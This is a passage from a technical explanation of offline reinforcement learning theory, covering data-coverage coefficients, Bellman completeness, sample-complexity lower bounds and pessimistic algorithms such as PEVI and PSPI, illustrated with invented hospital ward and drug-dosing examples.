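The error is proportional to √(*C*<sub>π</sub>/*n*), so a policy with four times the coefficient needs four times as many records for the same accuracy. The size of the function class has little effect because it enters through a logarithm. For infinite classes, such as neural networks, other measures of complexity replace the number of functions. The error does not depend on the number of states, so the result is useful for problems that are too large for a table.

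The bound is very loose as a practical estimate. With γ = 0.99, a coefficient of 2, a million candidate functions and a 5% chance of failure, an error of a tenth of *V*<sub>max</sub> would require about 34 million records, multiplied by the constant that ≲ omits. However, the number of records required does not grow exponentially with the length of the task.

### Why the learned policy must be covered too

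So far the policy was given in advance. A learner that has to choose one would naturally estimate the value of every candidate and take the highest. Call the best candidate π\* and the chosen one π̂. Because the estimate for π̂ is at least as high as the estimate for π\*,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The loss is at most the underestimate of the best policy plus the overestimate of the chosen policy, π̂. Requiring the data to cover the best policy is reasonable, since otherwise they contain little information about how to act well. But the overestimate is small only if the data also cover π̂, and nobody knows before training which policy that will be. The standard proof therefore assumes that the data cover all candidate policies, which is called all-policy coverage, and replaces *C*<sub>π</sub> in the bound with the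 largest *C*<sub>π</sub> among them. In the ward example, this assumption fails if policy B is a candidate, even if the learner chooses A.

The requirement can seem absurd even in a simple problem. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the example of a choice between two actions, where the behaviour policy usually takes the good one. Finding the good action should be easy, but the theory requires a coefficient large enough for the policy that takes the bad one. If the bad action appears once in a thousand records, that coefficient is 1,000.

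For a learner that simply takes the highest estimate, though, the requirement reflects a real danger. Suppose the good action succeeds 60% of the time and the bad one 40%, and the dataset has 3,000 records, three of them of the bad action. There is a 35% chance that at least two of those three succeeded. The bad action's estimated success rate is then 67% or 100%, and the learner prefers it to an action with thousands of records behind it. (Pessimism removes the second bracket, and with it the need to cover more than one good policy.)

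In some environments, no dataset can provide all-policy coverage. Suppose the environment is a tree in which each of |𝒜| actions leads to a new branch, so that after *H* steps the process arrives at one of |𝒜|<sup>H</sup> leaves. However the data are distributed, some leaf receives at most a share of 1/|𝒜|<sup>H</sup>, and a policy that always ends at that leaf has a ratio of at least |𝒜|<sup>H</sup> at the last step. With two actions and 20 steps, that is about a million, the same number that made importance sampling fail. Methods based on Q-values could pool the million action sequences in the one-state process because they all passed through the same state, but they can't do this in the tree, where every sequence ends in a different state.

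In *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Jiang (2019) used the tree to prove that no algorithm can avoid this sample requirement. Every leaf gives a reward with probability 1/2 except one, which gives it with probability 1/2 + ε. Finding that leaf takes on the order of |𝒜|<sup>H</sup>/ε² samples, even for a learner that can explore freely, so the difficulty comes from the environment as much as from the dataset.

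Coverage is attainable when a large number of possible observations come from a small number of situations. For example, a robot moving around a grid of 100 squares may never receive the same camera image twice. But if each image depends only on the robot's square, Chen and Jiang show that some data distribution covers every policy with a coefficient equal to the number of squares times the number of actions. With four actions, the coefficient is 400, however many images are possible. By contrast, Che points out that in the board game Go, some policy can reach almost any combination of position and move, so spreading the data evenly over all of them would make the coefficient enormous.

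### Covering features instead of actions

The coefficient *C*<sub>π</sub> allows for the worst Bellman error imaginable, including one that is zero on every recorded pair and huge elsewhere. A restricted function class may not be able to produce such an error. Jiang and Xie therefore describe two finer measures, which compare only the errors that functions in ℱ can actually have:

$$C_\pi^{\mathrm{sq}}=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2]}{\mathbb E_{d^D}[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2]}\qquad\qquad C_\pi^{\mathrm{avg}}=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\big(\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[f-\mathcal T^\pi f]\big)^2}{\mathbb E_{d^D}[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2]}$$

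Either can replace *C*<sub>π</sub> in the guarantee for a given policy. The one on the right is smaller because it averages before squaring, so positive and negative errors along the policy's path can cancel, as they do in the telescoping identity.

Both become easy to compute when Q-values are linear in a list of *features*, that is, numbers φ(*s*,*a*) that describe a state-action pair. If the backups are linear in the features as well, so is every Bellman error, and

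$$C_\pi^{\mathrm{sq}}\le\max_u\frac{u^\top\Sigma_\pi u}{u^\top\Sigma_D u}\qquad\qquad C_\pi^{\mathrm{avg}}\le\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[\phi]^\top\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[\phi]$$

Σ<sub>D</sub> is the average of φφ<sup>⊤</sup> over the data, and Σ<sub>π</sub> is the same average over the pairs that π visits. The vector *u* ranges over all directions in feature space, so the left-hand bound depends on whether there is any direction in which the policy's features vary a lot and the data's vary little. The right-hand bound involves only the direction of the policy's average features.

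The dosing example needs just two features, the constant 1 and the dose. Suppose the recorded doses are spread evenly between 20 and 80 milligrams, and the task lasts one step. The linear formulas then give:

| Policy | Density ratio | Squared-error measure | Averaged measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 mg for everyone | infinite | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 10 mg for a random half, 90 mg for the rest | infinite | 5.3 | 1 |
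| 400 mg for everyone | infinite | 409 | 409 |

None of these doses occurs in the data, so all three density ratios are infinite. The feature measures are finite because an intercept and a slope determine the value of every dose, and the data are informative about both. Under the second policy, an error in the slope shifts the estimates for 10 mg and 90 mg by equal amounts in opposite directions. These errors cancel, so the policy is as easy to evaluate as a fixed dose of 50 mg, even though the estimates for the individual doses may be wrong.

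This all assumes that the response is a straight line. In that case, a large enough dataset is sufficient to estimate the value of 400 milligrams accurately, even though nobody has ever given that dose. Otherwise the 409 is meaningless, and no amount of data on doses up to 80 milligrams would be enough to detect the mistake.

### Realizability and Bellman completeness

A function class ℱ satisfies *realizability* if it contains the true Q-function, either of the policy under evaluation or of the best policy. In supervised learning, a similar assumption is enough to learn from a reasonable number of examples if the class has limited complexity. The guarantee above used the stronger assumption of Bellman completeness, which requires the backup 𝒯<sup>π</sup>*f* to be in ℱ for every *f* in ℱ.

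It is needed because of how a learner has to measure Bellman error. The obvious procedure is to average the squared difference between *f*(*s*,*a*) and the target *r* + γ*f*(*s′*,π(*s′*)) over the records. But each record contains only one possible next state, while the Bellman error averages the target over all of them. Chen and Jiang show that the procedure therefore adds the variance of the target to the squared Bellman error. This extra term penalises functions for predicting different values in different next states.

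Suppose a state leads with equal probability to a good outcome worth 100 or a bad one worth 0, with no discounting. Half of the records start in this state and a quarter in each of the two outcomes. The true values are 50, 100 and 0. However much data there is, the function that minimises the average squared difference between each state's value and the reward plus the next state's value assigns 50, 75 and 25, because moving the two outcomes' values closer together reduces the variance of the next state's value by more than it increases the error at the outcomes.

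One remedy is to estimate the variance and subtract it. For each candidate *f*, the learner fits a separate regression to the targets and uses the remaining error as the variance estimate. The best predictor of the targets is 𝒯<sup>π</sup>*f*, so the regression works only if its function class contains 𝒯<sup>π</sup>*f*. If that class is ℱ, this requirement is Bellman completeness. Fitted Q-evaluation, which diverged in the previous section, needs the same condition.

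Adding functions to a class can destroy completeness. In the two-state example that diverged in the previous section, the functions had the form (θ, 2θ), and all true values were zero. The class that contains only θ = 0 is complete, since the backup of zero is zero. Adding θ = 1 breaks completeness, because its backup is (1.98, 1.98), which no θ can represent. The class of all pairs of numbers is complete again. Realizability holds in all three cases. In supervised learning, replacing a model that is too simple with a richer one improves the best available approximation or leaves it unchanged. With completeness, a larger network may satisfy the assumption less well than a smaller one, which makes it hard to know what to change when training goes wrong.

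Lee and colleagues sorted patient-days into 60 groups and kept a table. For learners of this kind, Chen and Jiang show that completeness holds exactly when all the states in a group have the same reward for each action and the same chances of moving to each of the other groups. A group that mixes patients who are improving with patients who are getting worse is unlikely to meet this condition.

### Coverage and realizability are not enough

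Completeness is a strong assumption, but Chen and Jiang conjectured that no algorithm could learn from a reasonable number of records with realizability alone, even under all-policy coverage. They could not prove this, and they explained why the usual methods of proof would fail. A standard proof constructs an exponentially long list of environments that are hard to tell apart. But a learner that knows the list can search it, and the number of records it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

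Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assumed that the Q-function of every policy is linear in *d* known features, and that the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as is mathematically possible. Under these assumptions, ordinary least squares works well for a one-step task, but they proved that for a task of *H* steps, any algorithm needs on the order of (*d*/2)<sup>H</sup> records to estimate a policy's value to within a constant. With 20 features and 10 steps, that is ten billion records. The environments in their proof have only two actions and a number of states proportional to *d* times *H*.

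The data are informative, but each estimation step multiplies the error from the previous step. Wang and colleagues show that repeated least-squares regression remains unbiased in this setting, but its variance grows exponentially, much as it does for importance sampling. Their result also applies to choosing a policy. If the learner must first decide whether to take a fixed reward and stop or enter the hard environment, it needs to know what the hard environment is worth to choose well.

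An environment with so few states would be easy to solve with a table and data spread evenly over all state-action pairs, so the difficulty may come from the dataset. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) describes a different set of problems that are hard even with the best dataset. The learner gets the best set of state-action pairs that anyone could pick in advance, along with the exact reward and transition probabilities at each pair. It still needs about (1/(1−γ))<sup>d</sup> pairs, where d is the number of features, which is ten billion for γ = 0.99 and five features.

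Bootstrapping itself is the obstacle here, since there is no sampling error left to multiply. Let the value of a state-action pair be its feature times an unknown number θ. Suppose a pair with feature 0.99 gives zero reward and leads to a pair with feature 1. With γ = 0.99, the Bellman equation is 0.99θ = 0 + 0.99θ, which holds for every θ, so even a perfectly accurate record of this transition contains no information about θ. In Zanette's problems, the pairs that would determine θ lie in a tiny region of feature space whose location depends on the environment. An online learner can use what it has already seen to find that region, but someone who fixes the whole dataset in advance cannot.

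Neither result settled the conjecture. Covering every feature direction is a weaker condition than covering every policy in the sense of density ratios, and in Zanette's environments no dataset could do the latter. Meanwhile a positive result made the conjecture look less certain. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) presents an algorithm that needs no completeness, in exchange for a stricter form of coverage: the probability of moving from any pair to a given next state must be at most *C* times that state's share of the data. (If every action has a fixed outcome, this allows no more than *C* different next states.)

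Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. The proof uses problems with two actions, a coefficient of at most 16 for every policy, and a function class with only two members, one of which is the correct Q-function for all policies. Even so, the number of records any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. Because the number of states can be arbitrarily large, no guarantee can depend only on coverage, horizon and the size of the function class.

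### Two environments that produce the same records

Their construction is simple enough to sketch. At the start the learner chooses between a safe action, with a known reward, and a risky one. The risky action leads to a random member of a hidden set, which is part of a huge collection of intermediate states. From a state in the hidden set, the process moves either to X, which pays 1 at every step from then on, or to Y, which pays nothing. From the other intermediate states it moves to Z or Y. No policy can reach those other states, because the risky action leads only into the hidden set. The learner has to decide which of two kinds of environment it is in:

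| | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden set, as a share of intermediate states | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a state in the hidden set | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from any other intermediate state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Later reward per step at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Records from intermediate states that lead to X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Long-run reward per step, risky action | 1/4 | 1/2 |
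| Long-run reward per step, safe action (without discounting) | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The safe action is better in the first kind and the risky action is better in the second. The data contain intermediate states in equal proportions, whether or not they belong to the hidden set, and the frequencies of X, Y and Z are the same in both kinds. The reward at Z would distinguish the two kinds, but the dataset has no records from Z, and the coverage condition does not require any because no policy can reach Z.

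A learner could distinguish the two kinds of environment by seeing the same intermediate state more than once. Two records from the same state are twice as likely to both lead to X in the second kind as in the first. Some records also show the risky action leading to a particular state, which identifies that state as a member of the hidden set, but this helps only if the dataset also shows where that state leads. Such repeats hardly ever occur when there are vastly more states than records.

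The two candidate functions do not help either, because each assigns the same value to all intermediate states. The reward at Z is set so that states inside and outside the hidden set are worth the same. Completeness fails because, in the first kind of environment, backing up the wrong candidate gives different values inside and outside the hidden set. A complete class would therefore have to contain a function that distinguishes states in the hidden set from the rest. Without knowing the set in advance, the class would need a function for every possible set, and there are so many that even the logarithm of their number is proportional to the number of states.

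Foster and colleagues trace the difficulty to *over-coverage*, meaning data on states that no policy can reach. Without the records from outside the hidden set, the learner could count how often intermediate states lead to X. In the ward, the 700 days with unchanged patients were useless for judging policy B but did no harm, because a table stores each state's records separately. A learner that almost never sees a state twice has to pool records from different states, and the irrelevant ones distort the result.

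Foster and colleagues' first theorem relies on unreachable states, which logs from real policies would not contain. They prove a second theorem for data that a mixture of policies could have generated. Here the irrelevant states are reachable but rare, and the dataset heavily over-represents them. The number of records needed again grows with the number of states, unless it is already exponential in the coefficient or in 1/(1−γ).

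Both theorems assume that the dataset consists of separate transitions, with no indication of which ones followed each other. Hospital and robot logs usually record this order. Knowing it would solve the problem in the first construction, because among trajectories that begin with the risky action, a quarter end in X in one kind of environment and half in the other. Che lists a later proof by Tkachuk and colleagues (2024) that, for linear functions, all-policy coverage and realizability for every policy do suffice when the data consist of complete trajectories.

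## How does pessimism make do with less coverage?

The standard proof assumes coverage of every candidate policy only to limit how much the learner overestimates the policy it picks. A pessimistic learner instead limits the overestimate by lowering each policy's estimated value until it is probably below the true value, then picking the policy whose lowered estimate is highest.

### One well-tested arm and twenty others

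The argument is simplest in a *bandit*, a decision problem with one state and one step, whose actions are called *arms*. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and the dataset holds 1,000 tries of it. Twenty other arms give 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the dataset holds one try of each. A *greedy* learner picks the arm with the highest average reward in the dataset. At least one of the twenty single tries almost certainly gave 1, since the chance that all gave 0 is about one in a million. The learner then picks an arm whose average in the dataset is 1 but whose expected reward is 0.2 lower than the first arm's.

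The *lower-confidence-bound* rule first subtracts a margin from each average. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use

$$b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

where |𝒜| is the number of arms, *N*(*a*) is the number of tries of arm *a*, and δ is the probability that some margin turns out too small. With 21 arms and δ at 5%, the margin is 0.058 for the well-tested arm and 1.83 for each of the others. The rule therefore rates the good arm at about 0.64 and a one-try arm with a perfect record at −0.83, and it picks the good arm.

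The proof takes two lines. Let *a*\* be the best arm, *â* the chosen one, μ the true means and μ̂ the averages. If every true mean lies within its margin, then

$$\mu(a^*)-\mu(\hat a)\;\le\;\mu(a^*)-\big[\hat\mu(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\big]$$
$$\le\;\mu(a^*)-\big[\hat\mu(a^*)-b(a^*)\big]\;\le\;2\,b(a^*)$$

The first step holds because the chosen arm's low estimate is below its true mean. The second holds because the rule chose the arm with the highest low estimate, and the third because the average for *a*\* is at most *b*(*a*\*) below its true mean. In the example, the loss is at most 0.116.

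The bound depends on no arm's margin except the best arm's. The other arms affect it through the logarithm of their number, so having a thousand one-try arms instead of twenty would raise it only to 0.146. The proof also works with any other arm in place of *a*\*. If one of the barely tested arms were actually the best, the rule might well miss it but would still do nearly as well as the well-tested arm.

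Without the margin, a larger dataset may not help. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every dataset size of at least 500, there is a bandit where the best arm makes up at least 91% of the data and the greedy learner still loses nearly 0.3 on average.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, attribute this failure to *spurious correlation*. An arm's average observed reward is an unbiased estimate of its true mean if the arm is picked in advance, but the greedy learner picks after seeing the data and tends to choose an arm whose average is too high by chance.

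### Subtracting a margin at every step

Jin and colleagues extend the rule to tasks of *H* steps with an algorithm called PEVI (pessimistic value iteration). It starts at the last step and works backwards:

1. Estimate the Bellman backup from the data, using the next step's low values as targets.
2. Subtract a margin Γ(*s*,*a*) from the estimate for each state-action pair.
3. Cut off any result below zero or above the largest possible remaining reward.
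4. Choose the action with the highest result in each state, and pass that result on to the previous step as the state's value.

The invented ward can serve as a test, with survival counted as 100 and death as 0 so that values are survival percentages. With eight state-action pairs and a 5% chance of failure, the bandit formula gives a margin of about 170/√*N*. The estimates below are also invented, including the value of 80 that a network predicts for the pair without records.

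| Day | State | Action | Records | Estimate | Margin | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Breathing more easily | Give | 10 | 100 | 54 | 46 |
| 2 | Breathing more easily | Withhold | 190 | 90 | 12 | 78 |
| 2 | Kidneys strained | Give | 0 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | Kidneys strained | Withhold | 100 | 60 | 17 | 43 |
| 2 | Unchanged | Either | 350 each | 70 | 9 | 61 |
| 1 | Breathless on arrival | Give | 300 | 66 | 10 | 56 |
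| 1 | Breathless on arrival | Withhold | 700 | 61 | 6 | 54 |

A greedy learner would choose policy B, which gives the drug on both days, and would predict that 93% of these patients survive. PEVI chooses policy A, which gives the drug on arrival and then stops. It estimates A's value at 56, although the true value is 80 if the plain estimates are right. The low estimate is a poor forecast, but PEVI uses it only to compare policies.

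The guarantee has the same form as in the bandit. If every estimated backup is within its margin of the exact one, the loss against the best policy π\* is at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

This is twice the expected sum of the margins of the pairs π\* visits. The bound also holds with another policy in place of π\*. For policy A it is 47 points, which is a weak guarantee. The three pairs A visits have margins of 10, 12 and 17, and A reaches the last two only some of the time. A hundred times as many records of each of those pairs would reduce the bound to about 5 points, while more records of the other pairs would hardly change it.

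For problems too large for a table, Jin and colleagues assume a *linear* decision process, where both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in *d* known features φ(*s*,*a*). The margin is then

$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda_h=\sum_{\tau=1}^{K}\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)\,\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)^\top+I$$

The matrix Λ<sub>h</sub> adds up the recorded features at step *h* over the *K* trajectories, and *I* is the identity matrix. The margin is large for pairs whose features point in directions that are rare in the data. If each pair has its own feature, the margin reduces to β/√(*N*+1). The scale β is a constant times *dH*√log(2*dHK*/ξ), where ξ is the chance of failure. If the data cover the features that π\* visits, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*.

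Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For any algorithm, there is a linear process and a dataset for which the expected ratio of the algorithm's loss to the same sum of square roots, without β, is at least a fixed constant. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a considerable factor, β. Splitting the data into *H* parts and using one part for each step reduces the *d* in β to √*d*, but leaves fewer records for each step.

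PEVI's guarantee does not assume any particular coverage, because the bound itself depends on coverage. The recorded actions also don't have to come from one fixed policy. However, the theorem does assume that outcomes depend only on the recorded state and action. If clinicians gave diuretics to patients who looked stronger in some way the records omit, the estimate would have an error that more records would not reduce. The margin would still shrink with every record, so this kind of pessimism does not protect against that error.

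### The worst value function that fits the data

Subtracting a margin separately at every pair can be more pessimistic than the evidence requires. In the dosing example, recorded doses run evenly from 20 to 80 milligrams and the response is a straight line. For a policy that gives 10 milligrams to a random half of the patients and 90 to the rest, PEVI uses the lowest plausible value at each dose. No plausible line is that low at both doses, because a line that is lower at 10 for the same average response must be higher at 90. The separate margins add up to about 2.5 times the penalty from the lowest plausible line for this policy.

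Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for the worst complete value function. For each policy π, they collect all functions in the class ℱ whose estimated squared Bellman error on the data, with the variance of the target subtracted, is at most ε. This collection is the *version space* ℱ<sub>π,ε</sub>. The learner rates π by the lowest value that any function in it predicts at the starting state *s*<sub>0</sub>, and picks the policy with the highest rating:

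$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F_{\pi,\varepsilon}} f(s_0,\pi)$$

The bandit proof carries over. If ε is large enough for the version space to contain the true Q-function of each policy, the rating of π̂ is at most its true value. It is also at least as high as the rating of any other policy π. The loss against π is therefore at most the true value of π minus its rating. By the telescoping identity, that difference is the average Bellman error of one function along π's own path, up to the factor 1/(1−γ), and the coverage of π limits it:

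$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

This guarantee is almost the same as the one for evaluating a policy named in advance, except that the number of candidate policies, |Π|, is added inside the logarithm. It depends only on the coefficient of the comparator π. In the ward example, the bound for policy A would use A's coefficient of 3.5, and B's infinite coefficient would not matter. Xie and colleagues actually use the smaller coverage measure that compares squared Bellman errors, so a policy can count as covered even if it takes unrecorded actions. If the data came from a single policy in Π, that policy has a coefficient of 1, and the learned policy can perform only slightly worse than it.

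The theorem also applies under partial coverage. A policy that visits unrecorded state-action pairs 1% of the time has an infinite density ratio. Xie and colleagues split its occupancy into a covered part and a remainder, and add a term to the error bound for the remainder that depends on how much the functions in the version space disagree there. The split occurs only in the proof, so it can be chosen to make the bound as small as possible. Several earlier algorithms required the user to set a threshold for what counts as covered, which is hard to tune without running the policy.

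The assumptions on the function class are as strong as before: realizability and Bellman completeness must hold, at least approximately, for every candidate policy. PEVI needs a stronger assumption. After it subtracts its margin, its value estimate is no longer linear in the features, so completeness of the linear class does not ensure that the estimate's backup is linear. A linear decision process does ensure this, because it makes the backup of *any* function linear. Under that assumption, when there are few actions, the error of Xie and colleagues' method is proportional to √(*d*/*n*) and PEVI's to √(*d*²/*n*). With 100 features, their method therefore needs a hundredth as many records to reach the same error.

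The same reasoning works for *model-based* methods, which estimate how the environment behaves and then plan using that estimate. The learner keeps every model that fits the data, rates each policy by its lowest value in any of them, and picks the policy with the highest rating. If the true environment is among these models, the loss against any policy is at most the gap between that policy's true value and its lowest value in the models. Uehara and Sun study this kind of pessimistic learner in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021). A class of models can also replace a complete function class. Jiang and Xie explain that anyone with a finite list of candidate environments that includes the true one can build a complete class by repeatedly adding the backups of all functions in all candidate environments. The logarithm of the class's size grows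 only mildly. However, the list must contain a correct description of the whole environment, which is a demanding requirement for camera images.

### A version that a computer could run

Rating every policy by its own version space is hopeless when there are astronomically many policies. Xie and colleagues offer a cheaper method, PSPI (pessimistic soft policy iteration). It starts with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random and repeats two steps. First it finds a pessimistic value function for the current policy π<sub>t</sub>:

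$$f_t=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\big[f(s_0,\pi_t)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(f,\pi_t)\big]$$

Here ℰ is the estimated squared Bellman error, and λ determines how much the function must respect the data. Then PSPI shifts probability toward actions that the function rates highly:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a|s)\,\exp\big(\eta f_t(s,a)\big)$$

After *T* rounds, the algorithm returns an equal mixture of all *T* policies, choosing one at random at the start of each run. The small step size η keeps the policy from switching abruptly to the actions with the highest values under the latest value function.

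PSPI has a weaker guarantee than the exact search. The exact search's error bound falls as *n*<sup>−1/2</sup>, where *n* is the number of records, so halving it takes four times as many records. PSPI's bound falls as *n*<sup>−1/3</sup> for linear functions and *n*<sup>−1/5</sup> in general, so halving it takes eight times as many records in the linear case and 32 times as many in general. Xie and colleagues consider the *n*<sup>−1/5</sup> rate conservative because the proof allows for far more policies than the algorithm may produce.

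*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a different kind of guarantee for PSPI when the function class contains every bounded value function. The guarantee holds for any bounded reward function that matches the recorded rewards on the support of the data, whatever its values elsewhere. PSPI does not need correct rewards outside the support because it already uses the worst case for them.

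### From expert data to mixed data

The 1/√*n* rate in these bounds seems too slow for expert data. If every recorded action is the best one, a learner can copy it in any state that appears in the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues asked whether a pessimistic learner can do as well as copying without being told who produced the data. They measure the data by *C*\*, the concentrability coefficient of the best policy, which is 1 for expert data and grows as more of the records come from other behaviour.

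The table gives their rates for *N* records and *S* states, without logarithms and constants.

| Problem | Loss of the lower-confidence-bound rule | Smallest worst-case loss of any rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, *C*\* below 2 | √(*C*\*/*N*) | falls exponentially with *N* |
| Bandit, *C*\* of 2 or more | √(*C*\*/*N*) | √(*C*\*/*N*) |
| One step, two or more states | √(*S*(*C*\*−1)/*N*) + *S*/*N* | the same |
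| Many steps, *C*\* below 1 + 1/*N* | *S*/((1−γ)⁴*N*) | *S*/((1−γ)²*N*) |
| Many steps, larger *C*\* | √(*SC*\*/((1−γ)⁵*N*)) | √(*S*(*C*\*−1)/((1−γ)³*N*)) + *S*/((1−γ)²*N*) |

For a one-step problem with 60 states and 6,000 records, the formula gives 60/6,000, or 0.01, on expert data, 0.08 at *C*\* = 1.5, and 0.21 at *C*\* = 5. The 0.01 comes from states where the dataset contains no example of the best action. The rest of the 0.08 and 0.21 arises because the learner has to compare competing actions by their noisy rewards. The rule never uses *C*\*, so it adapts to the quality of the data automatically.

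In a bandit, however, the lower-confidence-bound rule can be far from optimal. If *C*\* is below 2, the best arm accounts for more than half of the data, and a learner given this fact can pick the most common arm. With the best arm at 80% of 100 records, the chance that this fails is below one in a billion, while the bound for the lower-confidence-bound rule is still around 0.11. Larger margins would move the rule toward the most common arm, but Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single margin setting is optimal for *C*\* both below and above 2.

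With more than one state, the learner can't reliably find the best action by counting which one appears most often. At *C*\* = 1.5, the best actions may make up as little as two thirds of the records, and the remaining third can all show one wrong action in one state. If that state makes up a tenth of the cases the policy will face, the wrong action can appear there five times as often as the right one. The learner must then use the rewards, and the lower-confidence-bound rule is *minimax optimal*, meaning that no other rule has a smaller worst-case loss, up to logarithmic factors.

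For tasks with many steps, the rule may need up to 1/(1−γ)² times as many records as the lower bound implies, which is 10,000 times at γ = 0.99. The bounds also differ for data close to expert quality, because the upper bound contains *C*\* and the lower bound contains *C*\* − 1. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that the rule achieves *C*\* − 1, and they show this for one simple example.

### Greedy and optimistic rules can be minimax optimal too

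Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dispute what such optimality results establish. They study bandit rules that pick the arm with the highest

$$\hat\mu(a)+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N(a)}}$$

A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the greedy one, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule, which favors poorly tested arms. Optimism makes sense online, where the learner can use the information it gains from trying an arm, but offline it has no such benefit. Even so, Xiao and colleagues prove that all these rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor when the number of tries of each arm is fixed and α is not too far from zero. Their worst-case loss is on the order of 1/√*N*<sub>min</sub>, where *N*<sub>min</sub> is the number of tries of the least tested arm.

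The worst case is bad for every rule because it ranges over all possible means, including those where the best arm hardly appears in the dataset, and no rule can reliably find that arm. In the bandit where twenty arms were tried once each, *N*<sub>min</sub> is 1 and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, so even a rule that picks an arm at random would satisfy it.

Rashidinejad and colleagues' theorems cover only problems where the best arm makes up at least 1/*C*\* of the data. On these problems, the pessimistic rule's loss goes to zero as the data grows, while the greedy rule can keep losing a constant amount. The two results are compatible, and the disagreement is about which problems a rule should have to handle.

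Xiao and colleagues themselves offer two defences of pessimism. One is that it does best on more problems. In their simulations with 100 arms, the pessimistic rule did best when the behaviour policy mostly played the best or tenth-best arm, and the optimistic rule did best when the dataset had few tries of the good arms and many of the rest. With two arms, each rule was better on half of the problems. For larger numbers of arms, they gave plenty of data to a random subset, and the share of problems where pessimism did best approached 100%. Pessimism needs only one good arm in the well-tested subset, whereas optimism needs the subset to include every arm that is worse than some good one.

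In their second defence, they divide a rule's loss by the difficulty of the problem, measured by how accurately anyone could estimate the best arm's value if told which arm it is. By this standard, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a factor of √log *n* for every dataset, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily many times worse. But dividing by this difficulty reduces the penalty for missing a good arm that the dataset barely contains, which is the mistake a pessimistic rule makes. Xiao and colleagues call the result a characterization of pessimism. They also prove that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best minimax-optimal rule on every problem.

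The case for pessimism in a bandit depends on expecting the records to contain a good option. That expectation is reasonable for hospital records, since clinicians mostly prescribe what they believe works, but less reasonable for logs of a system that everyone agrees was bad.

A more recent objection comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible problems, and updates it with the data. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) compares greedy and pessimistic policies that use the same Bayesian reward estimate. On synthetic problems drawn from the prior, the greedy policy earned more on average. This must happen if the prior is correct, because the updated estimate is then the expected reward, and subtracting a penalty for uncertainty can only distort the choice.

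Such a greedy policy still makes some allowance for limited data. Under a prior that treats every mean between 0 and 1 as equally likely, one success in one try gives an estimate of 0.67, while 700 successes in 1,000 give 0.70. The Bayesian learner picks the well-tested arm without subtracting a margin, because the prior already pulls the one-try estimate down from 1. If the well-tested arm had succeeded only 65% of the time, the learner would switch to a one-try arm. That would be a mistake here, because those arms succeed 50% of the time, which the uniform prior does not reflect. The pessimistic guarantee holds for each problem separately and needs no prior.

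### Return, regret and improvement

Part of this dispute is about what the learner should try to achieve. The pessimistic rules above maximise the lowest plausible *return*, the reward that the policy collects. A learner could instead minimise the largest plausible *regret*, the shortfall from the best policy in the true environment. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward of 0.3 and another could give anything from 0 to 1. A learner maximising the lowest return would choose the known arm. One minimising the largest regret would choose the unknown arm, because its regret could be at most 0.3, compared with 0.7 for the known arm.

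A third option is to maximise the smallest plausible *improvement* over a reference policy. In the invented example below, a hospital that rarely prescribes a drug is choosing a policy, and its records are consistent with two environments. The reference policy is a national guideline the hospital has seldom followed.

| Policy | Value if the drug often harms kidneys | Value if it rarely does | Lowest return | Largest regret | Smallest improvement |
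|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 50 | 50 | **50** | 50 | −30 |
| Guideline dose | 40 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Guideline dose, stopped early | 45 | 82 | 45 | 18 | **2** |
| High dose | 35 | 100 | 35 | **15** | −5 |

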